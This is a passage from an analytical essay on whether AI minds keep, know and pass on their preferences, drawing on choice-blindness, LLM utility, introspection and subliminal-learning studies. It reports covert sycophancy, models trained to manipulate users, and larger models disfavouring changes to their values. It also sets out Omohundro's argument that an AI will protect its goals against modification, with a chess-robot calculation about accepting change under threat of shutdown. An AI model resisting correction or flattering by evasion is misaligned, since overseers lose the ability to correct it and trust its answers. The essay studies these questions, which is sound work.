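In Bostrom's other scenario, the minds remain conscious but have nothing to enjoy. Humour, love, games and art helped our ancestors to reproduce, or at least did them no great harm. Later, reproductive success might depend instead on dull, repetitive labour that improves the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

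Dancing well is hard to fake, so it shows that the dancer is healthy, and similar displays are common among animals. Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that such displays would preserve play. Many displays exist to attract mates, and uploads may not reproduce sexually. An auditor could inspect a mind directly and certify its abilities, much as lenders check bank statements instead of looking for expensive watches. And some displays, such as destroying one's own property in public, aren't worth having. He doesn't claim that either scenario will happen. He thinks only that the evidence gives no strong reason to expect anything better, and that it is therefore a mistake to trust evolution to keep producing good things.

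### Values that competition might recreate

Millidge is more hopeful about competition. In his December 2025 talk, he argued that fierce competition produced human values, so they can't be mere luxuries that competition would strip away. A group whose members help each other can defeat individuals who fight alone, so selection favours affection and loyalty. Such groups also need ways to stop cheating, and this need encourages anger at cheats and a sense of fairness. Cultures then turn these drives into ideas such as honour, duty and charity, and teach them to each generation. Many other animals have related drives, including curiosity and play. He suggests that if the same problems have led to similar solutions several times, a society of competing AIs might arrive at those solutions too.

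The logic of repeated dealings gives this some support. Suppose two traders each get 3 from a deal if both are honest and 1 if both cheat, while a lone cheat gets 5. If cheating once destroys trust for good, honesty is the better policy when the chance of another deal is more than 50 per cent.

But this is a reason to be honest only while honesty is profitable. Suppose that in one deal out of fifty, the other trader is about to leave forever, so cheating is safe and brings in an extra 2. A trader who could recognise these cases would gain an average of 0.04 per deal. If checking for them costs 0.1 per deal, a simple rule of never cheating does better. If faster computers cut that cost to 0.01, the trader who checks does better, and honesty becomes the result of a calculation rather than a value. Millidge himself raises the possibility that minds with enough computing power might cooperate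 in a recognisable civilisation while constantly working out when it would be best to betray one another, even if they usually concluded that they never should.

He mentions other conditions that might fail. A mind that is much stronger than its neighbours has less need to cooperate. If minds can read one another's thoughts, cheating may become impossible, and the values that guard against it may disappear too. Minds that can merge have less reason to learn to live with others. And a mind that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staplers have much less to trade with each other than two people with many different wants.

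Curiosity may have better prospects than honesty. Robson describes an experiment in which birds chose between two feeding places without knowing how likely each was to provide food. The birds gave up some food in the short run to find out more, and came within 5 per cent of the best possible result, although the exact solution to such problems is often very hard to work out. Faster computers make many calculations easier, but they can't show what an experiment will find before anyone has done it. However, a mind could explore because it had worked out that exploring was useful, without being interested in anything.

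That difference affects whether the values would be worth having. Someone who would leave as soon as a friendship stopped being useful is not much of a friend, and two corporations can honour their agreements for a century without either caring about anything. The AIs might also be loyal only to one another. Humans evolved affection under the same fierce competition, but they mostly feel it towards other humans and a few animals, and they farm many other animals for food.

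## How well minds know their preferences and pass them on

Hanson predicts that evolved minds will know what they value, but a mind can know a preference in more than one way. A mind has a preference if its choices follow a pattern. It may also be able to predict those choices, or to say what it wants and how much. And it may store the preference in a form that others can read and copy into another mind.

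Suppose the firm's engineer compares 100 pairs of otherwise equal bridge designs and chooses the one with an arch 90 times. She has a preference for arches, though she may never have noticed it. She can predict her choice between two new designs by imagining both and seeing which appeals to her, without knowing that the arch makes the difference. Once a colleague points out the pattern, she can report that she likes arches and would pay about 5 per cent more for one. But the firm can't find this preference in her file, change the 5 per cent to 10 or give the preference to the accountant, because it is spread, like a skill, over connections that also do other work. If the firm copied her words into the accountant's memory, the accountant would know that the engineer likes arches but might still prefer girders.

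A customer who wants to know which bridge she will choose needs only a good prediction. Minds that want to merge their goals need accurate reports of those goals, and a mind that designs its own successors needs its preferences in a form it can build into them.

### What people know about their own choices

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested whether people notice when they get something they didn't choose. They showed volunteers 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In three of the 15 trials, they used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, the volunteers missed 87 per cent of these swaps at the time, and 70 per cent were still undetected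 after the experiment. Psychologists call this effect choice blindness.

People also explain choices they didn't make. Some of the volunteers mentioned features that only the swapped-in face had. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* lists replications of choice blindness with consumer products, moral decisions and reports of symptoms. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that researchers compared how certain, specific, emotional and complex the explanations were, and found no significant difference between those for real and swapped choices. A listener therefore can't tell from the wording whether an explanation is mistaken. The swap can also change what people want. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes findings that people like the swapped-in option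 more within seconds.

Critics accept that people often let a swap pass and give reasons for the wrong picture, but doubt that they fail to notice it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 41 people choose between colour photographs on a computer and swapped the result in 8 of 30 trials. Participants reported 56 per cent of the swaps at the time and correctly identified 84 per cent after the experimenters told them about the swaps. They wrongly picked out only about 3 per cent of the other trials, which suggests that hearing about the swaps prompted few false memories. Their pupils also widened at swaps they hadn't mentioned. Nine of the ten people who had never mentioned a swap said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment.

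This doesn't explain every case. When Grassi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 23 people and black-and-white faces, participants didn't report 26 per cent of the swaps, either at the time or later. People may well miss a swap when the options are similar and they don't much care which they get.

People do better when researchers ask about their general preferences. Someone choosing a flat might give weights to its size, price and street noise. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) estimated such weights from people's choices and compared them with the weights those people reported. The average correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across their studies, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Between a third and a half of participants also correctly described the method they had used to choose, two to three times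 as many as expected by chance. People have a fair idea of what matters to them in simple, controlled choices, even if they sometimes defend a choice they never made.

### Whether language models have coherent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders, because some models favour whichever option comes first. They then gave every outcome a utility that varies from one occasion to the next, with mean μ and variance σ², and looked for the values that best fitted the answers. In this model, the probability of choosing x over y is

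P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x about 84 per cent of the time.

No utility function fits preferences that form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced them in less than 1 per cent. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models chose the outcome with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time, which is well above chance, though many of their choices still didn't match their utilities.

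The models' reports could also contradict their choices. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, but Mazeika and colleagues note that it may deny favouring one country's people over another's when asked directly. An outsider with thousands of its answers could therefore describe its preferences better than the model itself did.

One challenge to these results is that a model forced to answer A or B cannot express indifference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared how models ranked values in the abstract with the rankings implied by their choices in concrete scenarios. The two rankings agreed much better when models could give a neutral answer about their abstract values, because weak preferences dropped out. But when models could also be neutral about the scenarios, many kept answering "depends" or "equal", and the correlation fell to around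 zero or below. The gap between what models endorse and what they choose therefore depends heavily on how researchers ask.

Another challenge is that choosing between descriptions of tasks has no consequences for the model. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models perform the tasks they chose. In one experiment, models chose between two versions of a task, one twice as long as the other, such as alphabetizing 40 words or 80. Creative tasks such as writing metaphors served as a control, since a model that simply preferred to write less would choose the shorter version of those too. Models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, and the difference was larger in more capable models.

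The models also chose between real questions from the website Quora and questions the researchers had designed to find out what models write when they can write anything. Nearly every model preferred the designed questions. Models avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. On the researchers' scale, they would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because a model that avoids the question never has to flatter anyone.

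More capable models again had fewer cycles, partly because some weaker models favoured an option for its position. Without the models that did this most, the trend weakened for Quora questions and was no longer statistically significant for a set of workplace tasks. Wang and colleagues argue that it doesn't matter why a model is incoherent. That is reasonable for predicting its choices, but a habit of picking option A tells us little about what the model values.

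Wang and colleagues also think that training goals don't explain many of the models' preferences, since companies reward models for doing tedious work. But models first learn from human writing, which contains many complaints about tedious work, and the researchers couldn't test models at that earlier stage. It is also unclear whether a model loses anything by doing a task it would not have chosen. Wang and colleagues mention that Zhou and Ackerman tried to use models' preferences as incentives for better work, with no reliable effect.

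### Whether models can describe their own preferences

Models can sometimes predict their own choices better than other models can. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained models to predict how they would behave in hypothetical situations. These models predicted their own behavior better than other models trained on the same data about that behavior. A model could do this without knowing the reasons for its choices, by working out the answer it would give and then describing that answer.

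Jan Betley and colleagues tested reports more directly in 2025. They trained models to behave in a certain way, for instance with examples of risky choices, but never described the behaviour, and then asked the models about themselves. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of these tests. Models trained to gamble described themselves as risk-seeking in all their answers, and models trained to write insecure code said so in 85 per cent of answers. Models trained to manipulate a user into saying a secret word revealed this aim in 66 per cent of answers when the word was "ring" and 56 per cent when it was "spring".

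This knowledge was largely specific to each trait. Bozoukov and colleagues found one direction in the network's activity that made a model describe itself as a gambler, and another that made it describe itself as a writer of insecure code. Using the direction for one trait produced the right description of the other in only 10 to 22 per cent of answers. A model that can describe one of its habits may therefore be unable to describe the others.

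In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) point out that training a model to take risks might also train it to call itself a risk-taker. They therefore tested preferences too detailed to guess. They invented 100 buyers, such as a Macbeth shopping for a flat, and gave each one random weights for five features, so Macbeth might like low ceilings and hate natural light. Two versions of GPT-4o learned from 50 choices by each buyer and never saw the weights. When asked how heavily they weighed each feature on a buyer's behalf, the models gave reports that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights they actually used. Without the training, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01.

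Training the two models on examples of accurate reports for half of the buyers raised the correlation for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also improved their reports about preferences that nobody had trained into them, from 0.46 to 0.71 in one model and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the other. After this training, the models were about as accurate as people in the best human studies. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models looked inward, because learning a preference might also create a tendency to describe it correctly.

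The AI company Anthropic tried to test whether a model can look inward by changing its internal state and asking whether it noticed. The company announced the results in *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), and Lindsey (2026) describes the methods in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He recorded the network's activity when someone mentioned a word such as "dust", subtracted the average activity for other words, and added the difference to the network's activity while it answered a question about injected thoughts. To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then identify the thought correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in about 20 per cent of trials at the best settings.

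Lindsey's controls make some simpler explanations unlikely. In 100 trials without an injection, the model never reported an injected thought. The injections didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so they hadn't just made it agreeable. It still succeeded in 18 per cent of trials when it could talk about any concept it liked, so it probably wasn't claiming to notice a thought just so that it could talk about dust. However, when Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept.

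Noticing a change is also easier than identifying it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test with large open-weight models. These models could often tell that something had happened, but when they guessed what it was, they named common, concrete words such as "apple". In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised one model's detection rate from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. With nine possible concepts, a perfect answer carries about 3.2 bits of information, and the model's answers carried 1.05 bits.

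In a test similar to those for choice blindness, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude called it an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into Claude's earlier activity, Claude accepted the word as intentional. Claude was evidently consulting some record of what it had been about to say, but the experimenter could falsify that record. An owner who can edit a mind can change both what it wants and its evidence about what it used to want.

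### Four ways to give a successor the same preferences

Suppose the engineer wants to build a successor that will design bridges as she would. She could write an explicit objective, such as "maximise safety minus cost". Anyone can read this and copy it exactly, but it leaves out whatever she forgot or never knew about herself. If her real score is

safety + 0.5 × beauty − cost,

she prefers a bridge with a safety of 8, a beauty of 6 and a cost of 4 to a plain one with the same safety and a cost of 3. Their real scores are 7 and 5. By the written objective they score 4 and 5, so her successor builds the plain one. It also needs a way of measuring safety, and a poor measure would change the goal without changing a word of the formula.

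The engineer could put more into a written charter. She could write "Build handsome bridges when the budget allows", which covers beauty without putting a number on it, and add her reasons. Anthropic has used written principles like this to train its Claude models. But training may not give a successor the values its charter describes. For example, a model could learn to praise honesty and still avoid questions with unwelcome answers.

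A charter also depends on how well its writer can express her preferences. In an experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people made choices and wrote instructions, and one AI agent learned from the choices while another learned from the instructions. People then picked one of the two agents to decide for them, but they did not pick the better one significantly more often than chance. When the instructions and the choices conflicted, Claude was more likely than GPT to follow the instructions, so two successors may interpret the same person's preferences differently.

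The engineer could instead train her successor on examples of her choices. This can pass on tastes she has never put into words, but as learned dispositions spread through the successor's parameters. In the experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, training on 50 choices per buyer gave the models preference weights that correlated at 0.84 and 0.87 with the originals. If each successor learned only from 50 of its predecessor's choices, and the errors were independent, the correlation with the original would fall to about 0.42 after five generations (0.84⁵) and 0.17 after ten. More examples would slow this value drift.

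Learned dispositions are partly readable. Buchanan and Foster point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) that researchers can observe how a language model turns a list of options into a choice, which makes its preferences easier to inspect than a human's. The network gives each possible answer a score before it responds. If A scores 1 point more than B and there are no other options, the model will choose A about 73 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict a model's utilities from its internal activity, and their predictions were more accurate for larger models. But a researcher has to know which options to ask about, and the scores alone don't explain the choice.

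An exact copy keeps everything, including preferences that nobody has noticed, but it doesn't make any of them easier to read. Wishes about oneself become wishes about the copy, so a copy of the engineer will want its own bridge to win a competition, not hers. Error correction could protect a copy for a very long time, but exact copying works only if the successor has the same design. If the engineer wants a successor with a better kind of network, she has to translate her preferences by one of the other methods.

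### When traits pass on unnoticed

Even careful training can pass on traits that nobody meant to include. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues told a language model to be obsessed with an animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a second model on the numbers, which contained no mention of the animal. When the animal was the owl, the second model named it as its favourite 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent afterwards. They called the effect subliminal learning.

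A toy network with two weights, a and b, shows how this can happen. Suppose b measures how much the network likes cats, and the network answers a + b when asked for a number. A teacher and a student start with the same weights. The teacher then comes to like cats more, which raises b, and therefore its numbers, by 1. The student trains only on those numbers. Ordinary training splits the correction equally between the two weights, raising each by 0.5. The student's liking for cats has now risen half as much as the teacher's, although its training data contained nothing about cats.

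The toy example works only because matching weights do the same job in both networks, which needn't be true of networks that learned separately. Cloud and colleagues found that traits generally didn't pass between models that had started from different networks. Descendants of one engineer would be more likely than unrelated minds to pick up traits from one another, because they share a starting point and may well learn from one another's work.

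The effect is also less reliable than the owl result suggests. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that the student only sometimes acquires the trait, and attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that leaves a network's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additions. The study examined open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works. If the explanation is right, successors trained by other methods may not inherit traits this way. But even a weak effect would matter to someone who relied on reading the training data to catch such traits, because the numbers looked harmless.

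### Whether minds will make their goals explicit and protect them

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems will try to clarify their goals and keep them from changing. He calls such tendencies drives because they will be present unless someone deliberately counteracts them. His argument can be set out like this:

1. Realistic goals conflict, so a mind has to decide how much of one to give up for another.
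2. A mind that makes these trade-offs inconsistently wastes resources by its own standards.
3. A mind that can improve itself will therefore work out its trade-offs and record them as a utility function.
4. If the function changed, its future self would do less for its present goals.
5. So it will protect the function from change.

Suppose the engineer prefers steel bridges to stone ones, stone to concrete, and concrete to steel, and will pay 1 for each exchange. After three exchanges she has the bridge she started with and has lost 3. This gives her a reason to be consistent, but she doesn't need to write down a utility function to do so. She could remember her earlier trades and refuse any that would return her to a bridge she had already traded away.

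Omohundro illustrates the last two steps with a chess-playing robot in *rational agents have universal drives* (2013). If someone tried to change its goals so that it also valued playing checkers, it would resist, because it would then play less chess. For example, if it expected to play 100 games of chess without the change and 50 with it, the change would halve what it achieves by its present goals. But he allows that a very poor system might sell part of its goals to an advertiser, and that a defeated one might accept new goals to avoid destruction. If refusing meant that the robot had a chance p of being shut down before it played at all, it would expect 100(1 − p) games by refusing, so it would accept the change if p were above a half.

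Mazeika and colleagues looked for such a tendency in language models. They described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and asked the model to compare these futures with other outcomes. Larger models were more opposed to reversals of their stronger preferences. Mazeika and colleagues caution that disfavoring these futures doesn't show that the models actively resist changes to their values.

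The argument assumes a mind knows which goals to protect. A mind that doesn't know could damage its goals by making them explicit. If one of the models Plunkett and colleagues tested had replaced its learned weights with its own report of them, its preferences would have become quite different. Such a mind would do better to keep its old dispositions while it checked the written version against its choices.

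Waiting can also be worth more than protection. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that she really cares about bridges that last, and a 40 per cent chance that she really cares about the people who cross them. Giving her successors the right goal is worth 100 to her, and the wrong one is worth nothing. She can expect 60 if she fixes the first goal today, or 90 if she spends a year finding out which goal is right and loses 10 through the delay. She should fix the goal at once only if there is more than a one-in-three chance that a rival will rewrite her during that year.

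Omohundro could reply that she still has reason to protect her ability to find out what she cares about and act on it. That seems right if the answer already exists and she only has to discover it. She would then resist the rival but welcome an honest psychologist's help.

The argument is harder to apply to a mind that expects to learn better goals. A student may go to university hoping it will change her values, though she can't say in advance which changes would be improvements. If she has a fixed standard for judging them, she will protect that standard. But her education may change the standard too, and she may be glad of it. One could still describe her as maximising a broader utility function that values being educated highly, but neither she nor an observer who didn't know that function could predict which changes she would resist.
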